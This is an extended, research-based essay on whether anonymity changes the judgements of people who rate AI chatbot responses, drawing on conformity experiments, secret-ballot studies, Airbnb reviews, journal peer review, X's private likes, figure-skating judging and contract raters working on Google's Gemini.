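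Computer records can also reveal who gave an answer. A login, network address, submission time or payment for a completed task can link the answer to a person. If only one rater was working at three in the morning, the submission time identifies that rater. Raters usually can't see which records their employer keeps, so they have good reason to be unsure of their anonymity, even if worker identifiers never reach the people who train the model.

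### Making a true guarantee believable

A collector has to make the guarantee true before asking people to believe it. For sensitive ratings, that means asking only the demographic questions the analysis needs, with answers in wide bands, and publishing no totals for small teams. A fixed list of reasons can replace the comment box. Storing each rating without a number that links it to the same person's other ratings protects people best, but it stops anyone from finding raters who contradict themselves. A compromise is to link the answers within one short session that includes a few test comparisons, and use a new number for the next session.

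The Connecticut letter is a good model for the explanation. It told people what officials recorded, which was that someone had voted, and what they did not. A company could similarly tell raters that it records how many tasks they finish, so that it can pay them, but not which answers they choose. Otherwise, a rater who gets a personal reminder about an unfinished "anonymous" task will wonder what else the company knows.

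People may find a trial run more convincing than an explanation. Gerber and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students who walked through a mock polling place and practised voting were more likely to vote later. The practice may have taught them many things besides secrecy, but a similar session would be easy to set up for raters. New raters could complete a practice task and then see the exact record that the company would store, with no name or number on it.

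Raters would still have to trust that no other record existed. In the pygmy-possum experiment, the researcher made a show of deleting the search history, and any student who believed it was mistaken. An inspection by an outside body that is free to publish its findings would be more convincing than the company's own demonstration, unless the system is built so that even a dishonest company couldn't link answers to people.

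An employer's promise of anonymity is also less credible than the Secretary of State's promise of a secret ballot. Connecticut's voters were presumably worried mostly about neighbours or party workers, and the official who ran the election could plausibly promise that those people would not see their votes. Raters who fear their employer are getting the promise from the employer itself.

### What reassurance can cost

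Reassurance can also backfire by drawing attention to the risk. In Connecticut, turnout was 1.6 percentage points lower among past voters who received a secrecy letter than among those who received another official letter. That difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3.9 to +0.7 points), but it's the only direct sign in these experiments of how reassurance affects people who probably didn't need it.

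A test before the Iowa caucuses, where people vote in front of their neighbours, suggests how much harm a reminder about exposure can do. Gerber and colleagues cite Grose and Russell, who sent two messages that both mentioned that friends and neighbours would be present. One added that the vote was not secret, and turnout among those who received it was about 22 percentage points lower. Only 232 people received either message, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The added warning accurately told people that their votes were not secret, whereas a notice about anonymity tells them the opposite, but both make people think about who might be watching.

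Whether reassurance is worthwhile depends on how many raters already doubt that they are anonymous. Suppose a quarter of raters have doubts, and a notice convinces one in five of them, which reduces the share of doubters by 5 percentage points. If the notice also makes one in fifteen of the other raters suspicious, it adds 5 points, and the share of doubters stays the same. If fewer raters had doubts at the start, a much lower rate of new suspicion would be enough for the notice to do more harm than good.

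A company could test the effect of its anonymity notice by showing it to a random half of its raters and comparing how the two halves judge a set of contentious pairs and a set of dull ones. If the notice frees people to answer honestly, the ratings should change on the contentious pairs and stay much the same on the dull ones. If it makes people nervous, the contentious ratings should move towards the respectable answer, or more raters should skip those pairs. Asking raters whether they believe the guarantee would also help, though those who doubt it most have the most reason to hide their doubt.

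## What remains when nobody can know who answered?

Other people's answers can sway raters who see them, even when every rater is anonymous and believes it, and some raters will go on following norms they have internalised. In the classic experiments on group pressure, people who answered more privately still gave in to a wrong majority between a third and five-sixths as often as people who answered in public. Developers can prevent much of the influence of other people's answers by hiding them. It is less clear what, if anything, developers should do about internalised norms.

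### Agreeing with a wrong majority

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked male college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The 37 students who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's got fewer than 1% wrong. Another 123 students each joined a group whose other members seemed to be ordinary volunteers but were following Asch's instructions. All but one of these members answered aloud before the student did, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all chose the same wrong line. The students answered wrongly on 36.8% of those 12 comparisons. About a quarter of them gave no wrong answers on those comparisons, and about a quarter gave at least eight.

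Asch then tried a more private version with 14 students. Each arrived "late", and the experimenter made an excuse for having him write his answers down instead of calling them out. These students still heard everyone else choose the wrong line, but they were wrong only 12.5% of the time, and none of them followed the majority in choosing the most obviously wrong line.

Writing the answers therefore removed about two-thirds of the effect. With only 14 students, though, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Some of the remaining errors may have come from something other than trust in the majority's eyesight, because 13 of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the others'.

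Anonymity made much less difference in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with partitions and buttons. Participants made 24 comparisons on which everyone else was wrong. On average, they followed the others on 7.08 of these (about 30%) when face to face and 5.92 (about 25%) when anonymous. Many of the anonymous participants hadn't realised they were anonymous, so a clearer guarantee might have achieved more. Deutsch and Gerard report the difference as highly significant, but they had only 13 people in each group, and individuals varied widely in Asch's experiment, from no errors to twelve out of twelve, so the true effect of anonymity could be much larger or smaller.

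Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite another comparison, in which people conformed 58% of the time in public and 33% in private. All these studies compared different people, so differences between the groups could explain part of each gap. Sowden and colleagues instead asked the same 21 women to judge the shade of a square on a scale from 1 to 99 after hearing three assistants' answers. The women spoke some of their own answers and typed others. They moved towards the assistants' wrong answers even when they typed, and moved further when they spoke. The sample is small, but a scale can detect an influence too slight to make someone choose an obviously wrong line.

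### Writing an answer down first

Deutsch and Gerard also tested whether people would resist the majority better if they recorded their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Some participants used a pad whose writing vanished when they lifted its plastic cover, so nobody else could read it. Others used an unsigned sheet that they threw away, or a signed one that they handed to the experimenter. Other participants wrote nothing, but the experimenters told them the five most accurate of twenty groups would win tickets to a Broadway play.

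| What participants did before seeing the others' answers | Average errors out of 24, face to face | Average errors out of 24, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on the pad and later wiped it | Not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote a signed answer for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing, but their group could win tickets | Not tested | 12.47 |

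People who wrote down an answer before facing the others in person made fewer errors than anonymous people who wrote nothing. In this experiment, writing an answer first mattered several times more than anonymity did.

The signed sheet also worked better than the pad, which complicates the case for anonymity. An audience can make it embarrassing to abandon a judgement already on record. But the pad reduced errors by a third with no audience, so a company could get some of the benefit without names by collecting each rating before showing the rater anyone else's. This can't do much for raters who had no opinion to begin with.

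The chance to win tickets increased conformity. Participants whose group could win them followed the others on about half the comparisons, although they were just as anonymous and copying mistakes could only hurt their chances. Seven of the 15 said, unprompted, that they had felt an obligation to the group. They were strangers who had spent a few minutes together, so a permanent team of raters might feel this more strongly, especially if the company pays them for agreeing with one another.

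### When the majority might be right

Judging lines is a poor stand-in for judging chatbot answers because anyone can see which line is correct. People rely on others more when they are unsure. In half of the comparisons, Deutsch and Gerard removed the lines before anyone answered, and errors rose by about a fifth.

The encyclopedia article *Social Influence* describes a 1935 experiment in which Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but in the dark it seems to drift, so they could not see the correct answer. Groups gradually agreed on a distance, and when Sherif later tested the members alone, they kept giving the group's figure. Anonymity would have made no difference, because they apparently believed that figure.

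In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with students in Bern and analyzed the answers of 202 of them. Paying for correct answers reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. When five assistants gave the wrong answer, students were wrong 33% of the time without the payment, close to Asch's figure, and 25% of the time when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer.

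Paying people for accuracy reduces conformity less, or even increases it, when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. They also cite Bhanot and Williamson, who showed 391 people the most popular answer to each trivia question. People who could earn more for a correct answer chose the popular one more often. Copying the majority is sensible for someone who wants to be right but doesn't know the answer. For the same reason, a bonus for accurate ratings could make unsure raters less independent if they can see what others chose.

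Franzen and Mader also asked their students five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When all five assistants said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72% of the students also said yes, compared with 29% when all five assistants said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered aloud, so some may only have been avoiding an argument. All of them heard the assistants first, so the experiment can't show which figure was closer to what students would have said alone.

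An older study by Richard Crutchfield is closer to an anonymous rating. Franzen and Mader report that 19% of people judging individually agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those under group pressure. They describe Crutchfield's participants as anonymous, although he may still have known who gave which answer. With only 50 people in one group and 40 in the other, the 39-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, but the effect was probably large even though participants didn't have to speak in front of anyone.

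Taste can shift as well as opinion. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study by Ivanchei and colleagues in which people judged the attractiveness of photographs. What they learned affected both their answers and the standards they used to judge attractiveness. If the same happens to raters, someone who has spent months seeing colleagues mark long, polite answers as better may come to prefer such answers.

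### One early vote

Asch suggested a further experiment in which the majority would not be in the room and the person would only learn how other people had answered. Visitors to a website that displays a score are in much the same situation.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. According to UPI (2013), the researchers tracked 101,281 comments over five months, which received 308,515 ratings. They gave randomly chosen comments an up-vote or a down-vote as soon as the comments appeared. A false up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. Users tended to correct a false down-vote. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, describes the result in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* as path dependence, meaning that a comment's later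 ratings depend on its earlier ones.

A score that is one point higher carries no threat of punishment, so fear of an audience is an unlikely explanation for the herding. Muchnik and colleagues attribute it partly to changes of opinion, but also to more people voting and a general habit of voting up. The effect also varied by topic and by whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies, so loyalty may have played a part.

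Sowden and colleagues note that people conform less to a report of a group's answers than to a group they deal with directly. But even a small influence on each person can accumulate, because each changed vote becomes part of the score the next person sees.

A simple model shows how much precision this can cost. Suppose that raters choose between responses A and B one at a time, and that a share $p$ of them privately prefer A. Each rater after the first has an even chance of giving their own opinion or of copying an earlier vote picked at random. After $n$ votes, A's share is still $p$ on average, but its variance is

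$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The part outside the brackets is the variance for independent raters. With 100 raters, the part in brackets is about 5.2, so the result is only as precise as one from 19 independent raters.

Herding of this kind favours a response only once the early votes tip towards it. If opinion is evenly split and someone plants a first vote for A, on average about 55% of the next 99 raters choose A. An honest first vote from a rater who happened to start early would have the same effect.

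Anonymity changes none of these numbers because nobody in the model fears exposure. Raters who can see one another's ratings are therefore not independent, even if they are anonymous. Hiding the ratings until everyone has finished would prevent the copying, though raters could still pick up the majority's view from conversations, training examples or the guidelines.

### Norms that need no audience

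Anonymity should end only compliance, one of Kelman's three kinds of influence. Simply Psychology describes private agreement as temporary under the second kind, identification, and permanent under the third, internalisation. A rater who identifies with the job might therefore stop following its norms a few months after leaving, while one who has internalised them would still follow them years later.

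People may give respectable answers to manage the impression they make on others, or because they are deceiving themselves. A man who likes to think he is free of prejudice might read a joke that would have made him laugh in other company, decide that it isn't funny, and mark it down. Anonymity makes no difference here because he is protecting his own view of himself, and his rating would look the same as that of someone who disliked the joke.

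Asking people about their reasons might not help. Students in the written version of Asch's experiment said they expected the experimenter to compare their answers with the majority's, but said this hadn't influenced them. Asch gave their denials little weight. In his later studies, people who had resisted the majority under favourable conditions credited themselves and greatly underestimated how much the conditions had helped.

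### Teaching an AI to be fair

Raters have an unusual reason to follow a norm in private, because they know a machine may learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) uses the ultimatum game to study this. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so anyone who cares only about money should accept even $1.

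The researchers analysed the choices of 213 people who responded to 24 offers online, half of them apparently from other people and half from an AI. They told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the others did, but the two groups treated fairer offers alike. The apparent source of an offer made no clear difference.

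Self-interest can't be the whole explanation. People might have been training the AI to treat them well later, but in a second experiment, participants who knew that only other people would ever play against the AI they were training also rejected more unfair offers.

Participants gave up very little by rejecting an offer. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer had a 1-in-24 chance of costing 15 cents. People might be less principled if fairness cost them an hour's pay, but the small stakes are realistic for rating chatbot answers, where following a norm usually costs nothing.

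Being watched is a more serious problem for interpreting the results. A picture of a webcam reminded participants that an AI was learning from them, and it may also have made them feel watched. The researchers also had to link choices to accounts to pay the bonuses. Economists avoid this problem with double-blind games, in which even the experimenter can't tell who chose what. A double-blind version without the webcam picture would show how much of the extra fairness depended on an audience.

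Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU, the researchers' university. People again changed their behaviour when they believed they were training an AI. The change persisted after the researchers told them their answers no longer trained one, so they may have formed a habit or begun to hold themselves to a stricter standard.

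The researchers said the motive was unclear and took up the question in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025). Its three experiments examined whether people change their behaviour deliberately, to gain something, or intuitively, because of social norms. The researchers lean towards intuition. If that is right, telling raters to ignore the ratings' purpose may not work very well, because they aren't consciously considering it.

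People who know they are teaching a machine don't always teach it to be fair. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Experiment volunteers and strangers looking for entertainment may both change their behavior when they know a machine is learning from them, but in opposite directions.

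### Is a private norm a distortion?

In the example of 1,000 raters, anonymity raised response B's share from 40% to 52%, but 80 raters still marked A because they trusted their colleagues' judgment or felt they should mark A. If 50 of them were copying their colleagues' ratings, hiding those ratings would raise B to 57%. The other 30 are following a norm of their own. If they prefer B but suppress that preference, B's true support is 60%, but if following the norm is part of what they want, it is 57%.

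Sherif's experiment is a good argument for treating such norms as distortions. His participants sincerely repeated a figure their group had reached by accident for how far a light had moved, although the light had never moved. A rater who has spent a year in one team may have acquired a sense of what is offensive in the same way, and would report it honestly even when anonymous. Similarly, raters who have followed company guidelines for so long that they no longer notice will mostly report the developer's instructions as their own preferences.

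A norm can also persist after the threat that produced it is gone. A rater once disciplined for a blunt remark about immigration may still flinch at blunt answers on the subject years later, even alone at home. It would be odd to call this rater's choice free just because the person who disciplined them is gone.

Everyone learns their values from other people. A woman who thinks it wrong to mock disabled people probably learned this from her parents, and at first she may have obeyed them only to avoid a scolding. That doesn't mean she secretly wants to mock disabled people. A developer who could subtract everything raters had absorbed from other people would be left with a record of what amused or flattered them, which describes their values poorly.

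The developer also depends on internalised norms to get useful ratings. Anonymous raters who read both responses to the end, even though nobody could catch them skipping, do so because they think they should. So do raters who report an unpopular opinion honestly. Deutsch and Gerard similarly argued that groups can teach their members to trust their own experience, so that a social norm supports independence. Raters' norms of honesty and against cruelty both came from outside, so the developer can't treat the second as contamination for that reason while relying on the first.

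This shows that an internalised norm can be a genuine value, though not that every one is. Whether a person would keep a norm after learning its origin is a better test than the origin itself. Sherif's participants would presumably have dropped their figure if he had told them that the light was fixed, because they had reached it by mistakenly believing that the light moved. But the woman who remembers who taught her not to mock disabled people has no reason in that memory to give up the rule.

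Many AI ratings fall between these cases. A rater may mark down a blunt answer about immigration because "decent people don't talk like that". That reason is partly a value and partly a belief about what decent people think, and the belief could be wrong. The Berkeley students saw support for the proposal as the acceptable position, yet the proposal lost the anonymous vote. A norm that depends on such a mistaken belief is a good candidate for correction. Without evidence of a mistake, it seems more reasonable to count the norm as part of what the rater prefers, since otherwise the developer would be claiming to know the rater's mind better than the rater does.

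### Evidence that could separate the two

The easiest check is to ask the same people again later. If raters who have left a project stop following its norms after a few months, they were probably playing a role. If their answers change randomly over time, that suggests they had no settled preference. Answers that last are harder to interpret, because people can hold on to a mistake as well as a value. Sherif's participants kept their group's estimate when they were alone. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, mention a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had faced a group that unanimously disagreed with them.

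A developer could also ask raters to reflect. It might tell someone who avoids blunt answers how many people in an anonymous survey found such answers offensive, then ask for a new rating. If the rater changes the answer, the norm may have depended on a false belief about other people. But the rater may also be copying the majority in the survey, as Asch's students copied theirs. A safer method would be to give raters arguments on both sides, without saying how many people accept each, and let them think in private. Asking for written reasons could lead raters to choose whichever response is easier to defend.

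Ratings collected outside the workplace help show which norms belong to it. The same people could rate the same pairs for a university that has no guidelines of its own, or the developer could compare their ratings with those from another company or country. A norm that appears only at work probably comes from the job. Raters in both settings should be asked about the same use, since they may judge a reply differently for themselves and for the public.

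The best evidence would come from assigning new raters to teams at random. Suppose one team's existing members usually prefer blunt answers and another's prefer gentle ones. Six months later, both teams' newcomers could rate the same contentious pairs anonymously, without seeing anyone else's choices. Random assignment makes the two sets of newcomers alike at the start, apart from chance. If 60% of one set now prefer the gentle answers and 45% of the other do, the 15-point gap probably comes from what the teams taught them. If there is almost no gap, the newcomers either brought their norms with them or learned them from something both teams share, such as the company's guidelines.

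A gap wouldn't prove that the teams had corrupted anyone's judgement, because one team might have rightly taught its newcomers to notice when a gentle answer leaves out an important fact. The developer could check by including pairs in which one response contains a known error or omission. If the newcomers who changed their minds are also better at finding these flaws, the team has probably taught them something useful. Otherwise, the developer has less reason to prefer their ratings to the other team's.

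## What happened when other rating systems hid their raters?

Airbnb stopped hosts from reading a guest's review while they could still retaliate with a harsh one, and ratings fell. Figure skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge gave which mark, and favouritism towards compatriots grew. X hid each person's likes from other users, and researchers detected no increase in likes on controversial posts. Each change removed a different audience, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

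### Guests who feared a bad review

Airbnb guests and hosts rate each other. Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that Uber and Upwork also use two-sided ratings, and that platforms use such data to remove bad participants. A poor rating can therefore cost someone their income, so people have a reason to discourage poor ratings.

Until July 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as its author submitted it, and both sides had 30 days after checkout to write one. If a guest complained about a dirty bathroom on the first day, the host had a month to respond with a complaint about the guest. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes the replacement system, in which both sides had 14 days and Airbnb published nothing until both had written or the time had run out. A host who read a bad review could therefore no longer respond with one.

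*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an Airbnb experiment that hid some users' reviews until both sides had written and showed other users' reviews immediately. Hiding reviews made people less likely to retaliate or to answer one kind review with another, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, perhaps because writing one let them see the other person's review early.

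Airbnb's new system took away hosts' easiest way of punishing guests, but it did not make guests anonymous, because hosts still eventually read each review with the guest's name on it. A guest who felt awkward about criticising someone who had cooked them breakfast would have felt just as awkward as before. The fall in ratings therefore probably understates how much guests would have changed their reviews if hosts could never identify them.

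The delay also kept each person's opinion independent of the other's. Under the old rules, whoever wrote second could usually read the first review, and a host who had just read a warm one may have sincerely remembered the guest more fondly. This is informational influence, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of politeness. Ratings may also have fallen partly because some of the extra reviews came from dissatisfied guests who would otherwise have kept quiet, like the Berkeley students who abstained when their votes were public, and not only because the same people became franker.

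Fradkin and colleagues found that franker reviews did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor listings win bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones.

### Reviewers who signed their names

Scientific journals usually hide reviewers' names from the authors whose papers they judge, though the editor knows who everyone is. Several journals have tested what happens when reviewers lose this anonymity.

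*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the *British Medical Journal* that sent each paper to two reviewers. Reviewers were randomly assigned either to be named to the paper's authors or to stay anonymous. Two editors, who did not know which group each review came from, rated the reviews, as did the paper's corresponding author. Naming reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reviews, their recommendations or the time they took, but it made them more likely to decline to review.

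*Open peer review* (Walsh, 2000) reports a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* with a different result. Signed reviews were better and more courteous than unsigned ones, and reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, found the evidence on quality neutral or positive overall. It also cites an analysis of journals that let reviewers choose whether to sign, in which signed reviews were 15% longer. Signing may make people write more, or the people who choose to sign may be more thorough or confident.

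Courtesy and leniency are different. An author may learn more from a polite review than from a rude one, so a more polite tone could be an improvement. But a reviewer who recommends publication because the author might one day judge the reviewer's own work is falsifying a preference. In a preference comparison, raters only pick an option, so they can be kind only by changing their verdict.

These trials may understate how much being named affects reviewers, because the most nervous ones could opt out. BMJ reviewers could refuse once they knew that authors would see their names, and Walsh's trial included only reviewers who had agreed to sign. Those who remained were presumably the least likely to change their opinions when authors knew who they were.

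In a second BMJ trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers that the journal might post their signed reviews online, where anyone could read them, not just the paper's authors. According to a summary in *Open peer review* (2011), from EASE, an association of science editors, this again had no important effect on quality, though it may have reduced the number of willing reviewers and made reviews slower. The BMJ thought the ethical case for openness outweighed these drawbacks.

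In all these trials, the editor could see who had written each review. The anonymous reviewers had no need to impress the authors, but they were still accountable to the editor. That may be why those at the BMJ did as well as named reviewers, while the anonymous students in the pygmy-possum experiment grew careless.

Raters' names can also leak from the editor who holds them. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found that about 35% feared being identified if a conference published their reviews, while about 45% did not. The fear was much weaker among people who were happy to comment under their own names. The survey also cites a 2013 finding that 84% of respondents considered anonymity important for their reviews.

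Their fear was reasonable. ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, kept reviewers' names confidential, but during reviewing a flaw in the review platform exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total, according to *ECHO* (2026).

### Private likes on X

On 12 June 2024, X hid who had liked each post. The post's author and X could still see this, but a user's employer, relatives and followers no longer could. Likes still affected what X recommended. If users had been holding back likes because those people could see them, posts that were embarrassing to endorse should have gained likes.

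Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, using 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, made in the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. The "high-risk" accounts belonged to politicians, political influencers, OnlyFans creators and people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists. The "low-risk" accounts belonged to actors, gamers, singers and technology influencers.

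Likes rise and fall for many reasons, so Chuai and colleagues compared the change in likes on high-risk accounts with the change on low-risk accounts. If likes had risen by 5% on high-risk accounts and 4% on low-risk accounts, they would have attributed roughly 1% to the new rule. They also compared likes with reposts on the same high-risk posts, because reposts stayed public.

| Comparison | Estimated change in likes | 95% confidence interval |
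|---|---|---|
| All high-risk accounts, against low-risk accounts | +1.0% | −2.3% to +4.4% |
| Listed extremists, against low-risk accounts | +6.4% | +1.2% to +12.0% |
| Left-leaning political influencers, against low-risk accounts | +12.6% | +6.1% to +19.5% |
| Likes on high-risk posts, against reposts of them | −1.0% | −2.5% to +0.5% |

The increases for extremists and left-leaning influencers disappeared when Chuai and colleagues compared likes with reposts, so they are weak evidence of hidden sympathy. The estimate for actors was also positive, at 11.4%, although few people risk their reputation by liking an actor's post. These groups were probably gaining attention for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as the approaching presidential election.

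Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American users how likely they would be, from 0 to 100, to like posts on various subjects if their likes were public and if they were private. Privacy raised the average answer by three to five points on every controversial subject. For immigration and border security, it rose from 38.6 to 43.7. The average didn't clearly change for art or for charities that fight hunger, but it rose by 3.7 points for pop culture. The increase on controversial subjects was 5.8 points among people with household incomes of at least $70,000, who may have more to lose, and a statistically uncertain 2.0 points among the rest.

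These answers imply an increase of 8% to 14% for the controversial subjects. If real likes had risen in proportion, the study of posts should have detected the increase. Chuai and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between what people intend and what they do. The survey may also have exaggerated people's intentions, because each person answered for both public and private likes and could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

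Many users also didn't know about the change, and 46.5% of survey participants first learned of it from the questionnaire. This is the problem of perceived secrecy again. If only about half of users knew, the expected increase would shrink to between 4% and 7%, and the estimate in the first row of the table doesn't quite rule out the bottom of that range. Chuai and colleagues reply that the result was the same four months after the change, and that people who had already heard the news answered the survey much as everyone else did. The survey answers are weak support, since every participant knew about the change by the time they gave them.

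The comparison with reposts is harder to dismiss because its interval ends at 0.5%. But the gap between likes and reposts had already deviated by more than 4% in two of the weeks before the change, so the comparison is less steady than the narrow interval suggests. Chuai and colleagues also conclude that the effect is truly zero, based on a test that treats changes of under 1% as negligible, but an interval that reaches 4.4% doesn't justify that. The data still make a large effect, like the one at Berkeley, very unlikely.

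Several things could explain why onlookers mattered so little. Some users already kept a second account for opinions they didn't want linked to their names. A few heavy users and bots produce much of the activity on X, and bots have no reputation to protect. Nobody has to like a post, so users who hesitate can scroll past it whether likes are public or private. The null result is therefore a good reason to doubt that hiding people from bystanders always reveals suppressed opinions, but it is a poor estimate of how anonymity would affect raters who have to pick a response.

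### Judges whom nobody could check

Each national federation chooses the judges its country sends to figure-skating competitions. BuzzFeed News reported that, according to current and former officials, federations want judges who will give their own skaters the best marks.

After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) adopted reforms that included hiding which judge gave which mark. Smith, who writes about skating, explains that the supposed purpose was to keep federations from pressuring judges. Secret ballots are meant to protect voters in the same way. Anonymity should also discourage two judges from trading votes, since neither can check that the other kept the bargain.

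Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, compared 16 figure skating competitions held from 2000 to 2002, when the International Skating Union still posted judges' identities, with 23 held from 2002 to 2004, after it had stopped. Even when marks are anonymous, a researcher can check whether skaters do better with a compatriot on the panel. According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz found that secrecy had increased favouritism towards home-country skaters. He recommended publishing each judge's marks again, in a database that independent researchers could search for signs of bias.

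Anonymity was only one part of the reforms, so this comparison can't show that secrecy alone caused the increase. But if judges had favoured compatriots mainly because they feared their federations, favouritism should have fallen once the federations could no longer see the marks. BuzzFeed News suggests that judges may be acting partly out of patriotism, perhaps without knowing it, and secrecy wouldn't remove that bias. Anonymity might even have made patriotic judges less careful, because it also hid their marks from journalists, rival federations and statisticians.

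The federations may also have kept some of their influence. A judge could still tell his federation what mark he had given. The federation couldn't verify this, but it could see how its skaters had done and decide whether to send him again. Skating panels are small enough for one judge's help to matter. A Chilean landlord had no such power over a single secret vote, because one worker's vote made no visible difference to the result.

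A 2014 proposal to end anonymity at the ISU won 30 votes to 24, according to Smith's sources, but failed because it needed two-thirds. South Korea voted to keep anonymity, although a petition there protesting the women's result at that year's Olympics had drawn two million signatures. In June 2016 the ISU voted to name judges again. KSL's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* reports that the outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed this because he feared a return of the collusion behind the 2002 scandal.

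Judges still favoured skaters from their own countries when marks were published under their names. BuzzFeed News (2018) found a home-country bump of 3.4 points in 17 high-level competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, and 3.9 points across the 250 performances at the 2018 Olympics. This favouritism may have changed the final standings in at least two cases. The figures use a different method from Zitzewitz's, so they can't be used to tell whether favouritism fell after 2016.

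Names made national bias much easier to find. Suppose that nine judges mark a skater, the score is a simple average, and one judge adds 3.4 points for a compatriot. Without names, a researcher sees only a score about 0.4 points too high, which a good performance could easily explain. With names, the researcher can compare that judge's mark with the other eight and check whether the same judge does it repeatedly. After the 2018 Olympics, the ISU suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters (Dumoulin and Mercier, *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*). Outsiders would have found it hard to make that case from anonymous marks.

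A developer can catch careless raters with a few test comparisons, but those tests may miss biased ones. A biased skating judge may pay close attention and mark every skater accurately except compatriots. An AI rater who favours one company's chatbot, or one side of a political argument, could likewise pass every test that has an obvious right answer. The developer would find the bias only by looking at many of that rater's choices together.

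### A name for the record, but not the real one

Twitter tried to protect its raters while keeping their records. Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The pilot began in January 2021, and in November Twitter introduced aliases, automatically generated names with no public link to a contributor's account.

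The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) quotes the company as saying that pilot contributors "overwhelmingly" preferred aliases, and that the preference was strongest among women and Black contributors. These groups may have expected the most abuse under their own names. If so, naming contributors would have made some of them cautious and also changed who took part, much as signing drove some reviewers away from the BMJ.

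Birdwatch's guide for contributors gave two other reasons for using aliases. Readers would judge the note rather than its writer, and people might feel more comfortable criticising their own political side without "peer pressure or retribution". The second reason concerns conformity, but Twitter based it on research into aliases elsewhere and described it as a potential effect. Twitter could have tested it by giving aliases to a random half of contributors and comparing how often people in each half rated against their own side.

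Twitter worried that hiding names would weaken accountability, so it gave every alias a public profile. Each profile lists the contributor's past notes and how others have rated them, according to Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program*. Someone who writes misleading notes builds up a bad record without anyone learning who they are. X also publishes the data and the algorithm behind the notes, so outsiders can look for the kind of pattern that skating's anonymous marks concealed. A note appears publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful, which limits the effect of allies voting together.

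A lasting alias also weakens anonymity, because it links a contributor's ratings just as a stored rater number does. X could presumably match an alias to a person at any time, because it created the aliases for accounts it already knew. Most volunteers probably don't mind, since they fear other users more than the company. A paid rater whose employer held the list of aliases would be in a worse position.

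## Who can see the people who rate AI behaviour?

Contract workers, ordinary users, visitors to public websites and people who join public consultations all rate AI behaviour, and different people can see each group's answers. Contract workers are the most exposed, because the company that pays them can usually see their answers, and their colleagues may too. Hiding their names from the AI developer does not change this. Some companies also select or check raters by how well they agree with one another, which rewards conformity even when nobody knows who gave an answer. There appears to be no published experiment on how much AI ratings change when raters become anonymous.

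### Raters who work for a contractor

Google gets many of its ratings through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose workers judge the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google's search results. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reprints in full a *Guardian* investigation that drew on interviews with 10 current and former GlobalLogic employees. One said that in a typical task she reads a prompt and two responses, picks the response that best fits the guidelines, and marks any violations. Other raters then judge the same case. If their answers differ, the raters hold a "consensus meeting", where she said the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers".

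Colleagues learn which raters disagreed with them, and supervisors follow each rater's work. One rater said a supervisor called her into a meeting about her productivity and told her to "just get the numbers done". Raters also have jobs to lose. Pay started at $16 an hour, and workers said repeated layoffs had cut the workforce to about 1,500.

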